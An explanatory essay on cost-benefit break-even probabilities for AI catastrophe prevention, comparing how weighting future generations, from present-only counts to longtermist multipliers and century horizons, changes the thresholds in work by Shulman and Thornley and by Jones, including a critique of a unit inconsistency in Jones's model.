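# Partial weighting and finite horizons for future generations in AI risk break-even estimates

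## What a break-even probability is and where future people enter it

The break-even probability of an AI catastrophe is the probability at which a given programme to prevent it is worth exactly what it costs. The programme is worth more than it costs only if the true probability is higher. The method comes from cost-benefit analysis, which governments use to assess road barriers and clean-air rules. Economists and philosophers have recently applied it to the risk that advanced AI kills everyone.

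Most inputs to the calculation are familiar: a cost, a guess at how well the programme works, and a money value for sparing people a risk of death. Future people are harder to account for. If everybody dies, no later generation comes into existence, and people disagree by many orders of magnitude about how much that adds to the loss. Some estimates leave it out and count only people alive today (a present-generation estimate). At the other extreme, some defenders of longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future are a key moral priority, count every possible future person in full. Positions in between can move the break-even probability by a factor of two or by a factor of a thousand.

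### The terms

An AI catastrophe is an event caused by advanced AI that kills all or most people. Authors use different thresholds. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, set theirs at 5 billion deaths, for nuclear wars and pandemics as well as AI. The Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models extinction. "P(doom)", an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster, is broader. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), it generally covers human extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation.

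These differences change the break-even calculation. A disaster that kills 5 billion out of 9 billion people does five-ninths as much harm to the living as extinction would, and if the survivors rebuild, later generations will still exist. Permanent disempowerment might kill nobody, in which case a calculation based on deaths would leave it out. So a survey answer about "doom" is not directly comparable with a break-even probability for extinction. The running example below assumes extinction.

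Mitigation spending is money spent to lower the probability of AI catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley have in mind research on making very powerful systems do what people intend, research on how neural networks work internally, and work on norms and institutions. They guess that all this might cost the US government up to $10 billion over a decade. Jones recommends far more. The low end of his recommendation is 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, as Gilson (2026) reports in an article for Stanford's business school.

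The value of a statistical life is the money value governments put on preventing one expected death, inferred from what people pay for small reductions in risk. In an example from the US Coast Guard, people want about $132 each to face a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. A hundred thousand such people would together want $13.2 million, and on average one of them would die. That total is the value of a statistical life, and it does not put a price on any particular person's life.

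Researchers estimate these amounts by asking people directly, or from what people pay for smoke alarms and bike helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as their base year. Jones uses a rounder, more cautious figure of $10 million.

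A life-year is one year lived by one person. Officials who want to distinguish a death at 30 from a death at 85 can value life-years instead of lives, and *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, gives a standard monetary value for both. The choice of unit matters for future people because a newborn has a whole life ahead, while the average living person has perhaps half of one left.

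Estimates of the value of a statistical life depend on income, as Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) note in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, so a dollar figure from one country or year applies poorly to others. Dividing the figure by a year's consumption per head mostly corrects for this. Jones's $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumed in 2023.

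### The formula

Start with expected loss. If a catastrophe has probability $p$ and would cause a loss $L$, the expected loss is $pL$, an identity that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out in a more general form. Now suppose a programme removes a share $r$ of the risk, so that the probability falls from $p$ to $(1-r)p$. The expected loss falls by $rpL$, and that is what the programme is worth. Set it equal to the cost $C$ and solve for the probability:

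$$p^{*} = \frac{C}{r\,L}$$

The loss has two parts. Write $V$ for the value of the people alive today and $F$ for whatever value an analyst assigns to the future people whom the catastrophe would prevent. Jones treats them in just this way, as an extra term added to the value of present lives. The multiplier $m$ is the value of everyone counted divided by the value of people alive today, so $m = (V+F)/V = 1 + F/V$, and $L = Vm$. Hence

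$$p^{*} = \frac{C}{r \times V \times m}$$

In words, the break-even probability is the cost divided by the product of the share of the risk removed, the value of people alive today and the multiplier. In a present-generation estimate $F$ is zero and $m$ is 1. Doubling the multiplier halves the break-even probability. (British officials have a general name for this sort of threshold, a "switching value": the value of a key variable at which a project stops being worth the money.)

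The running example is a programme that costs 1% of GDP a year for ten years, or 0.1 of a year's GDP in total, and removes a tenth of the risk. The lives of people alive today are worth 120 years of consumption per head, which is Jones's figure after an allowance for ten years of ageing and discounting. Treat consumption and GDP as equal, as Jones's model does. Then, counting only people alive today,

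$$p^{*} = \frac{0.1}{0.1 \times 120} = 0.83\%$$

or 1 in 120. It may be easier to see per person. With US GDP at about $86,000 a head, the programme costs each American $860 a year, $8,600 over the decade. A tenth of 0.83% is a cut of 0.083 percentage points in the risk of death, and at 120 years of income per life (about $10.3 million) that cut is worth $8,600.

Some of these inputs are shaky. Americans consume less than GDP per head, and with Jones's separate figures ($56,000 for consumption and about $85,000 for GDP per head) the break-even probability is nearer 1.3%. According to Shulman and Thornley, studies of what people will pay for safety often use risk changes of about 1 in 10,000. The change here is eight times that, which is a moderate extrapolation. It is less obvious that a price for one person's separate risk also applies to the risk of everybody dying together.

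The share of the risk removed is by far the least certain number. If the programme removed a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth, break-even would rise to 8.3%. The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) are far more optimistic. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, they estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. With that estimate, the formula gives a break-even probability of about 0.003% for the United States alone, without counting any future people. So a disagreement about effectiveness can change the break-even probability as much as a multiplier of 300 would.

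Still, the ratio between one multiplier's break-even probability and another's doesn't depend on any of these inputs, and that makes a fixed example useful for comparing moral positions:

| Multiplier | Break-even probability | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83% | 1 in 120 |
| 2 | 0.42% | 1 in 240 |
| 3 | 0.28% | 1 in 360 |
| 10 | 0.083% | 1 in 1,200 |
| 100 | 0.0083% | 1 in 12,000 |

Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% should fund this programme whatever they think about future people, while someone who puts it at 0.1% should fund it only if they use a multiplier above about 8.

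### Counting everyone equally

The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper shows how large the multiplier could get. It assumes a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, with ten billion lives in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so that future would contain $10^{17}$ lives, and a 0.1% chance of it gives $10^{14}$ (a hundred trillion) expected lives. This is at the low end of what longtermists use. Greaves and MacAskill call $10^{14}$ their "restricted" estimate, and think any reasonable figure is at least $10^{24}$ once space settlement and conscious digital beings are included.

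The restricted estimate gives about 12,500 expected future people for each of the roughly eight billion alive now. If each counts as much as a living person, the multiplier is about 12,500 and the break-even probability in the running example drops from 1 in 120 to 1 in 1.5 million. (It would roughly halve again if we also counted that a future person has a whole life ahead, while a living person has about half of one left.) Greaves and MacAskill regard a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century as highly conservative, and that is about 1,500 times the break-even probability of 1 in 1.5 million.

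With a multiplier of this size, the probability has almost no effect on the decision. Removing a tenth of a 1% risk would be worth 1,500 years of GDP, which is more than any society can spend, so almost any programme that reduced the risk at all would be justified. Shulman and Thornley say that the longtermist argument "overshoots" for this reason. They argue that governments following it consistently would pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, build sealed underground colonies to restart civilisation, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures. Voters would throw out any government that tried. This is an objection to basing public policy on the argument, which could still be correct.

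Geruso and Spears (2023) instead challenge the population figure, objecting that population scientists do not project anything like the vast future numbers in longtermist writing. The human population will probably peak this century, and quantitative projections beyond 2100 are rare, according to Spears, Vyas and colleagues. A smaller population figure substantially raises the break-even probability. If only another 100 billion people ever live, the multiplier under equal counting is about 13.5 and the break-even probability is 0.06%, which is low but not absurd.

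The formula uses the expected number of future people, and a small chance of an enormous future dominates that number. Greaves and MacAskill point out that assigning a 50% chance to there being no future people only halves the figure, while a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies a modest estimate by a hundred. A demographic argument for a small expected number therefore requires near certainty that the large futures won't happen, and a projection of low fertility doesn't provide it.

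Greaves and MacAskill count conscious digital beings among future people, and they note that an AI that took over might go on to settle other star systems. In that case there would still be future people after the catastrophe, and the loss would depend on how well their lives went. Multiplying headcounts leaves this out because it assumes that nobody comes after us.

### Limiting the claim of the future

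Anyone who finds a multiplier of 1 too small and a multiplier of 12,500 too large needs a rule for what goes into $F$. Let $B_t$ be the value of the lives lived in year $t$, measured as if people were living them now, and let $w_t$ be the weight those lives get. Then

$$F = \sum_t w_t\,B_t$$

where the sum runs over the lives that people not yet born would lead. Counting everyone equally sets every $w_t$ to 1. There are three obvious ways to hold the total down:

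- **A horizon** is a date after which lives no longer count. The weight is 1 up to that date and 0 afterwards, so an analyst might include children and grandchildren and stop there.
- **A weight that decays with time** shrinks by a constant percentage each year. If the yearly rate is $\rho$, then $w_t = 1/(1+\rho)^t$. When welfare counts for less only because it comes later, $\rho$ is the pure rate of time preference. (Going from a particular rate to a multiplier also takes assumptions about population.)
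- **A fixed reduced weight** is a constant fraction, say a tenth, at which every future person counts, whenever they live.

Under the first two, adding another million years of civilisation changes $F$ by little or nothing, provided the population doesn't grow as fast as the weight decays. A fixed reduced weight scales the total down without capping it, so the size of the far future still matters.

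### Two different decisions

Everything so far concerns how much to spend on safety, assuming the technology is coming anyway. Jones makes that assumption explicit and contrasts it with an earlier paper on whether to build the technology at all: if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year but carried a one-time risk of killing everyone, how much risk would be worth taking?

The two calculations are easy to confuse because both produce a threshold probability of catastrophe, but the thresholds work in opposite directions. Safety spending is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe is above its threshold, while building the technology is worthwhile when the probability is below its threshold. Giving future people more weight can only lower the break-even probability for safety spending, as long as their lives are worth living. The effect on the threshold for building isn't obvious in advance,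 because future people stand to gain from the technology as well as to lose from the catastrophe.

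## Estimates that count only people alive today

Most economists and philosophers who use a multiplier of 1 use it as a lower bound, not because they think future people are worthless. Giving future people extra weight only lowers the break-even probability, so a programme that is worth its cost for people alive today is also worth it on every view that gives future people more weight. Someone who counts a hundred trillion future people can therefore support the same budget as someone who counts none.

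Other people believe that only people alive today should count. They argue that death deprives a living person of something, whereas someone who is never conceived doesn't exist to be deprived. On this view, extinction would be terrible because eight billion people would die, and the absence of later generations would not make it worse. Shulman and Thornley don't endorse this view, but they observe that many people reject the premise that the nonexistence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, and they want an argument that doesn't depend on that premise.

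Counting only people alive today gives a lower bound on a programme's benefits, so a programme that passes the break-even test on that basis is worth funding. One that fails might still be worth funding, depending on how much weight future people get.

### The democratic argument

Shulman and Thornley also leave out the far future for a political reason, arguing that voters would reject the sacrifices a longtermist policy demands. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis starts from what citizens will pay to make themselves safer, so the policies it supports rarely require much more from them than is in their own interest. It is also familiar, because American presidents since Reagan have ordered federal agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, and courts have struck down rules when agencies ignored the results.

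Shulman and Thornley think longtermists would lose little by accepting this, because the best ways to reduce the risk of extinction are mostly also cheap ways to save people who are already alive, and because the returns on further spending soon diminish. They illustrate the second point with engineered diseases. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a disease infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research practices would halve the first probability and better monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but whichever comes second removes only a quarter of a point. If governments have already funded everything that passes a normal cost-benefit test, the remaining measures will achieve less than they appear to.

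That example uses invented numbers to show how returns could diminish. Nobody has measured how quickly they diminish for AI safety, so the claim that a policy based on ordinary analysis would reduce extinction risk "almost as much" as a longtermist policy is a judgement.

The democratic argument also applies mainly to very large multipliers, such as those in the thousands. A government that used a multiplier of 2 or 3 would spend somewhat more on safety and would have no reason to abolish pensions. Shulman and Thornley also accept that longtermists may try to persuade their fellow citizens, and they think governments should fund whatever citizens are then willing to pay for out of concern for the future.

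### The $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley's calculation covers a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI risk that the United States might fund over ten years. Most of the money goes to pandemics. They take the Biden administration's request of $88.2 billion over five years for biological defence and double it to cover the decade. They add about $122 billion for a network that would test waterways and wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens, up to $10 billion for reducing the risk of nuclear war, and up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The total is about $320 billion, and they use $400 billion to be safe.

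The benefit side goes as follows:

1. The package lowers the chance of a catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe by their definition kills at least 5 billion of the world's fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least five-ninths as much, or 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
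4. The authors suppose that the government pays all the costs at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end of the decade, and they discount at 7% a year. That leaves $646 billion.
5. About 80% of the American life-years saved belong to people already alive in 2025. Their share is $517 billion.

The last figure is the present-generation estimate, and it exceeds the cost by 29%.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the package reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that differ in all the ways we are uncertain about our own. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of those worlds. They call that a low bar, and their best guess is five times higher. It does seem low, but it is still a guess. If the true figure were below 0.077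 points, the package would cost more than it is worth to Americans alive today.

A break-even probability can be calculated from their inputs, though they don't give one. They borrow risk estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of catastrophe over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Combined and spread evenly over the century, these come to about 1.85% a decade. A cut of 0.1 points removes about a twentieth of that risk. If the package removed the same share of the risk at any level, it would break even at a probability of 1.4% for the decade, not far below 1.85%. With their best guess of a 0.5-point cut, the break-even probability drops to about 0.3%.

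Several of Shulman and Thornley's other choices make the case look weaker than they believe it is. They use the lowest official value of life and a high discount rate, and they leave out foreigners' lives and the smaller disasters that the package would also prevent. Another valuation, often used in health economics, makes the case weaker. At $100,000 per quality-adjusted life-year (a year lived in full health), they find that the package is worth about $412 billion, still just over $400 billion. But if only 80% of that benefit goes to people alive today, their share is $330 billion, which is less than $400 billion and barely more than the itemised $320 billion.

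None of these totals is an estimate for AI alone, because the authors don't divide the 0.1 points among the three dangers. But we can calculate what the AI spending would have to achieve. If a cut of 0.1 points is worth $517 billion to living Americans, then $10 billion spent on AI breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.0019 points, or about 1 in 52,000. Ord's 10% per century is roughly 1% per decade, so the spending would need to remove about 1/540 of that risk. This target is much easier to meet than the one for the whole package, and it doesn't depend on counting future people. One could still doubt that the money would achieve this, for instance because nobody yet knows which research will matter.

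### Countries that could not justify it alone

The United States is a favourable case because it has many citizens and a high value of a statistical life, though even it could not justify every useful programme by counting only its own people. A government that counts this way includes only the deaths it prevents at home, but a global programme costs the same whichever country pays. For a country with a tenth of America's population and half its value of a statistical life, the same 0.1-point cut would be worth about $32 billion, or about 8% of the $400 billion cost.

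Shulman and Thornley reply that countries can share the cost. On their cautious numbers, a $1 trillion programme that reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone but worth funding for a group of nations that split the bill. Since American spending makes everyone safer, the United States also has grounds to ask others to contribute.

The arithmetic works, but the other countries might not pay, because each is better off if its neighbours pay for the safety it enjoys. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), the economist Judith Chevalier looks for evidence in spending on asteroid defence, which, like AI safety, benefits countries that don't pay for it. She reports that the United States spent less than $2 billion on it from 2015 to 2024. Europe spends about half as much per head, and other countries spend almost nothing. Even with a generous allowance for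 costs, the American figure implies a value of only about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the comparable benchmark. Cooperation on AI may be harder still, because a country that holds back on AI gives up income that its rivals can collect.

This evidence also bears on the claim that voters would accept spending guided by cost-benefit analysis. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence, and 60% wanted it to be the agency's highest priority. So governments can fall far short of the benchmark even on something the public supports. Chevalier suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths, or that they may be poor at judging very small probabilities. The first explanation would be a problem for every present-generation estimate, because all of them calculate the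 value of preventing extinction by adding up individual lives. The second would not affect the estimates and would explain why nobody acts on them. The survey makes the second seem more likely, though respondents could express support without having to pay for it.

### Jones's model

Jones asks how much to spend on reducing AI risk before another dollar stops being worth it, rather than starting from a given package. The first comparison is with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones grants that the comparison is loose, since the pandemic was short and nobody showed that 4% was the right amount, and builds a model for a better estimate.

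The model has one representative person with income $y$, who spends $x$ on safety and consumes the rest, $c = y - x$. After a period of $T$ years comes a single moment of danger, at which everyone dies with probability $\delta(x)$. More spending makes that probability smaller. Survivors go on to enjoy the rest of their lives, worth $V$. The person chooses $x$ to maximise

$$u(c) + (1-\delta(x))\,\beta V$$

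where $u(c)$ is the satisfaction from consumption during the period and $\beta$ discounts what comes after it. At the best choice of $x$,

$$u'(c) = -\delta'(x)\,\beta V$$

This is the first-order condition. The left side is what the person loses by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the gain from spending that dollar, which is the extra chance of survival times the value of surviving. While the right side is larger, spending more makes the person better off. If the right side is smaller even for the first dollar, the best amount to spend is zero.

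To get numbers, Jones needs a formula for how risk responds to money:

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha x}$$

With no spending, the risk is $\delta_0$. Unlimited spending would remove a fraction $\varphi$ of it, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones fixes $\alpha$ by guessing $\xi$, the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate.

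| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending, $\delta_0$ | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Fraction of the risk that money can remove, $\varphi$ | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates, $\xi$ | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the moment of danger, $T$ | 10 | 5 to 20 |

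Ageing and discounting reduce the value of life to the 120 years used in the running example, and the baseline gives no weight to future generations. In slides from August 2025, Jones assumes that spending a full year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

With these inputs, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk lowers the best amount to 8.3%. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best amount is 5.9%. Since all the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing values at random from the ranges in the table. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Allowing risks of up to 10% raised the average to 20.7%.

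In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari (2023) of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual, and whether anyone can separate spending on safety from decisions about how fast to develop AI. (The title slide is dated 2023, although the paper under discussion is from 2025.) Most proposals to reduce the risk would also affect development, so their cost would include losing some of AI's benefits. Lashkari also put question marks beside the step that turns a value of $100,000 per person for avoiding a 1% risk into an amount to spend, since that step depends on how well the spending works.

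### A problem with the units

There is a more basic difficulty, which neither Lashkari nor Chevalier raises. It takes only the paper's own numbers to see it.

Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and reduces the risk by 0.33 percentage points. If a life is valued at 120 years of consumption, that reduction is worth 0.0033 × 120, or about 0.4 years of GDP. The supposedly best programme therefore returns about 25 cents on the dollar. Smaller programmes also cost more than they return. Spending one year's GDP cuts the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth 0.3 years of GDP, and even the first dollar spent returns only about 42 cents.

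The result also conflicts with the rule of thumb in the paper's introduction, where Jones values avoiding a 1% risk at $100,000 per person, a little more than one year's GDP per head. He says this could justify spending 5% to 10% of income a year if the danger comes within ten to twenty years. Those figures are for removing the whole 1% risk, but the baseline programme costs more and removes only a third of it.

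The cause seems to be that the model mixes decades with years. Its period lasts ten years, and a footnote sets one year's GDP at $x = 1/T$, so that $x = 1$ means the income of the whole decade. The value of life, however, goes in as 180 (later 120), which is a number of *years* of consumption. In units of a decade it would be 18 (later 12). As a result the risk falls as it would after ten years of spending, while the person gives up only one year's worth of consumption. Charging for all ten years means multiplying the cost side of the first-order condition by $T$:

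$$T\,u'(c) = -\delta'(x)\,\beta V$$

This changes the level of risk at which any spending is worthwhile. As Jones set the model up, the first dollar pays if

$$\delta_0 > \frac{1}{10 \times 0.693 \times 0.5 \times 120} = 0.24\%$$

Here 0.693 is $-\ln(1-\xi)$ with $\xi$ at 0.5, the other 0.5 is $\varphi$, and the 10 is the number of years of spending that reduce the risk. If the cost also covers ten years, the 10 cancels and the threshold becomes 2.4%. The baseline risk of 1% is above the first threshold but well below the second, so optimal spending falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero. A rough calculation suggests that the share of simulation runs with zero spending would rise from a third to about 85%.

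The problem applies to the March 2025 version of the paper, and the August 2025 slides contain the same model and results. The abstract of the published chapter, Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), keeps the main conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. Jones repeated the 8% average in Gilson's January 2026 article.

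The conclusion may well survive at higher levels of risk. Charging for ten years has exactly the same effect on the answer as dividing the initial risk by ten, so Jones's original results still hold for risks ten times as large. Someone who puts the risk at 5% should spend 8.3% of GDP a year, and someone who puts it at 10% should spend 15.8%. Those two probabilities happen to be the median answers, depending on the wording of the question, in the survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites. (The survey asked about permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and not only about the next decade, so the researchers' estimate for Jones's scenario would presumably be lower.)

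The other way to rescue it is to suppose that spending reduces risk more effectively than Jones assumes. If halving the removable risk took a tenth of a year's GDP rather than a full year's, the corrected model would call for spending about 2% of GDP a year at a 1% risk. That assumption isn't extreme, since Shulman and Thornley suppose that $400 billion, or 1.3% of a year's GDP, would remove about a twentieth of the risk they consider. Under Jones's formula, the same amount removes less than half a percent of it. This difference in assumed effectiveness is the main reason why their package passes a cost-benefit test that counts only people alive today and the corrected version of Jones's programme doesn't. The running example, in which a tenth of a year's GDP removes a tenth of the risk, is about three times as optimistic as Jones's baseline, so it breaks even at 0.83% rather than about 2.4%.

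Jones (2026) makes a more modest proposal in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calling it easy to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, on safety. Over ten years, spending at that rate would have to remove about 2.8% of a 1% risk to pay for itself among people alive today. At Jones's baseline effectiveness, it would remove 1.1%. So even this smaller sum is justified only if the risk is higher, the spending is more effective, or people who don't exist yet are given some value. At a 1% risk and Jones's other baseline values, any multiplier above 2.4 would justify the first dollar.

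## Counting the next few generations

Some people who take extinction risk seriously favour a horizon of about a century, which gives a small multiplier, somewhere between 2 and 4.

### The case for a century

In *Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2022) recommends focusing on people alive today and on a foreseeable future of "several decades to a hundred years". He thinks a 1% chance of extinction should be a major focus of global attention and that even a one-in-a-billion chance should be taken seriously. He objects only to justifying this caution by what might happen a million years from now.

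One reason to stop at about a century is that it roughly covers the people whom today's adults will know. Someone who has a child at 30 this year might meet a grandchild in the late 2050s, and if that grandchild lives 80 years, he or she will die in the 2130s. Schwitzgebel describes caring intensely about his children, substantially about their children and somewhat about the generation after that. (Whether this kind of partiality is a good basis for public policy is a separate question.)

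Another reason is that forecasts get worse further into the future. Boaz Barak (2022), in *Why I am not a longtermist*, thinks we can estimate the probability of events decades away to within a factor of ten at best, and that nobody can know what effects a particular technology will have had a hundred years from now. Nuclear war, climate change and AI safety all became worries within the last century. Barak still wants society to prepare more for near-term risks. He says that if somebody makes a convincing case that humanity faces destruction soon, most people will agree to act, whether they think extinction is twice as bad as the death of half the world's people or vastly worse.

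Population forecasts can change quickly. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) estimates an 80% chance that the world's population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

There is little evidence that institutions plan on this scale. The UN's population projections stop at 2100, and few others go further, but this seems to reflect how far ahead demographers are willing to forecast. It doesn't show that any institution has decided that people born in 2130 don't matter.

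A horizon limits whose lives count, not when the catastrophe might happen. Scott Alexander comes close to merging the two in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. He observes that most existential risk probably falls before 2100 and that typical projects against pandemics or nuclear war aim at the next 10 to 30 years, so they might save you and everyone you know. He concludes that longtermism and thoughtful short-termism rarely disagree in practice. But even for a disaster in 2040, which falls inside any horizon worth considering, the size of the loss depends on how many later people count.

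### The arithmetic with a constant population

Imagine a population of constant size $N$ in which everyone lives for 80 years. The average person is 40 and has 40 years left, so people alive today have $40N$ life-years to lose. Suppose also that every life-year has the same value, regardless of who lives it or when.

A horizon of 100 years could mean either of two things. It could include only the life-years that people live before the cut-off. With $N$ people alive in each of the 100 years, that makes $100N$ life-years, and

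$$m = \frac{100}{40} = 2.5$$

Or it could include the whole life of everyone born before the cut-off, even the years that come after it. With $N/80$ births a year, $1.25N$ people are born in a century, and at 80 years each they will live $100N$ life-years. These come on top of the $40N$ belonging to people alive today, so

$$m = \frac{40 + 100}{40} = 3.5$$

In the running example, the break-even probability falls from 0.83% to 0.33% if we count life-years before the cut-off and to 0.24% if we count whole lives. The two multipliers differ by exactly 1 at every horizon because people alive on the cut-off date will have $40N$ life-years ahead of them, the same as people alive now, and only the whole-life count includes those years.

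| Horizon | Multiplier, life-years before the cut-off | Break-even | Multiplier, whole lives | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1.25 | 0.67% | 2.25 | 0.37% |
| 100 years | 2.5 | 0.33% | 3.5 | 0.24% |
| 200 years | 5 | 0.17% | 6 | 0.14% |
| 1,000 years | 25 | 0.033% | 26 | 0.032% |

Counting only life-years before the cut-off gives odd results when the horizon is short. A 50-year horizon leaves out the old age of today's children, and a horizon below 40 years gives a multiplier of less than 1, which would mean that considering the future makes people alive today less valuable. The whole-life count is closer to what people seem to mean when they say they care about their grandchildren, since they don't expect to stop caring at a cut-off date such as 2126.

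Even with the more generous count, a century horizon puts only a modest value on removing tiny risks. With a multiplier of 3.5, removing a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction would be worth about $12 million to the United States. By contrast, Schwitzgebel sketches, in order to reject it, a longtermist calculation in which a one-in-a-billion chance of saving $10^{18}$ future lives is worth a billion lives, which would surely justify spending a trillion dollars.

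Some of the increase over the present-generation estimate doesn't require any view about people who might never exist. A catastrophe ten years away would kill children born in the meantime, so even someone who thinks that never being born is no loss has a reason to count them. In Shulman and Thornley's calculation, these children account for a fifth of American life-years, and including them gives a multiplier of 1.25.

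A ten-year delay also leaves today's people with less to lose, because they will be older and some will have died. In the constant population, they would have about 31 life-years left per head instead of 40, and the century multipliers would rise to about 2.9 and 4.2. These multipliers may suit the running example better, because its value of 120 years of consumption per life already allows for ten years of ageing. With them, the break-even probability would be 0.28% or 0.20%. The rounder multipliers of 2.5 and 3.5 are close enough for comparing moral positions.

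### The same count with UN projections

The real population changes in size, and not everyone lives to 80. The UN figures in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) rise from 8.3 billion people in 2026 to a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Adding them up year by year gives about 733 billion life-years from 2026 to 2100. Assuming the decline keeps speeding up as it does in the 2090s, the last 25 years of the century-long horizon add roughly 250 billion, for a total of about 980 billion.

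People alive today also have more than 40 years left on average. UN life tables reproduced in GeoRank's *Life expectancy* appear to give a 30-year-old 48 more years, and the average across all ages is probably nearer 45. That gives about 370 billion life-years for the present population. Dividing 980 by 370 gives a multiplier of about 2.6.

The whole-life count needs births. There were 132 million in 2025, according to Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, and the UN expects about 135 million a year for two decades before a slow decline. If births then fall steadily to 100 million a year by 2125, about 12 billion people will be born within the horizon. At 80 years each, they will live about 970 billion life-years, and the multiplier is about 3.6. (World life expectancy is now 73.8 years, as Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026) reports,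 but it was 46.4 in 1950, so 80 seems a fair average for people born over the next hundred years.)

The projections give 2.6 and 3.6, almost the same as with a constant population. The future population is larger than the simple model assumes, but living people also have more years left to live than it assumes, and the two corrections nearly cancel. The break-even probabilities are 0.32% and 0.23%.

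Birth rates could fall faster than the UN expects. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) includes a scenario in which the population peaks at only 8.9 billion, in 2053. If it then shrank by half a percent a year, the coming century would hold about 780 billion life-years instead of 980 billion. The multiplier for life-years before the cut-off would drop from 2.6 to 2.1, and the break-even probability would rise from 0.32% to 0.40%. The change is small for such a different demographic future because even a steep fall in fertility takes a long time to reduce the total. Most of the people who will be alive in the next few decades have already been born, as have many of the parents of the rest.

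Over longer periods, birth rates matter much more. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) follows the UN projection to 2100 and then moves each country's fertility gradually towards a common level. If that level is 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020, only about 30 billion more people will ever be born. If they live 80 years each, the multiplier with no horizon is about 7.4, and the break-even probability is 0.11%. For East Asia's rate of 1.2, *With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears, 2023) lists only about 20 billion future births, which gives a multiplier of about 5. So if fertility stays low permanently, a century horizon includes at least half of all the life-years anyone could count, and counting everybody instead changes the multiplier by a factor of about two.

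Fertility might also recover. In the projections by Spears and colleagues, a recovery to replacement level that begins in 2125 leaves a stable population of about 8 billion, while one that begins in 2175 could leave as few as 2 billion. They cite an estimate by two other demographers that fertility has a 90% chance of being below replacement in 2250 and in 2300. The other 10% matters a great deal to somebody who counts all future people, because a stable population adds life-years for as long as it lasts, but somebody who counts only the next century can ignore it.

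### Jones's extra generation

Jones tests a similar position by adding one future generation to the model of AI safety spending. That generation is as large as the present population, and Jones values each newborn life at twice the remaining life of the average American, who is around 40. The future generation is then worth twice as much as the present one, so the multiplier is 3. Jones considers this conservative, because people living after a successful transition to advanced AI might be much richer and live longer.

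In the constant population, $N$ people are born every 80 years, so this is the same as an 80-year horizon on births. At the world's present rate of about 135 million births a year, $N$ births would take only about 60 years.

Counting the extra generation nearly doubles the best amount to spend in Jones's baseline case, from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP a year. The extinction risk remaining after this spending falls from 0.67% to 0.56%. In the simulations with varied inputs, average spending rises from 8.1% to 18.4% of GDP, and the share of runs in which it is best to spend nothing falls from 33% to 15%.

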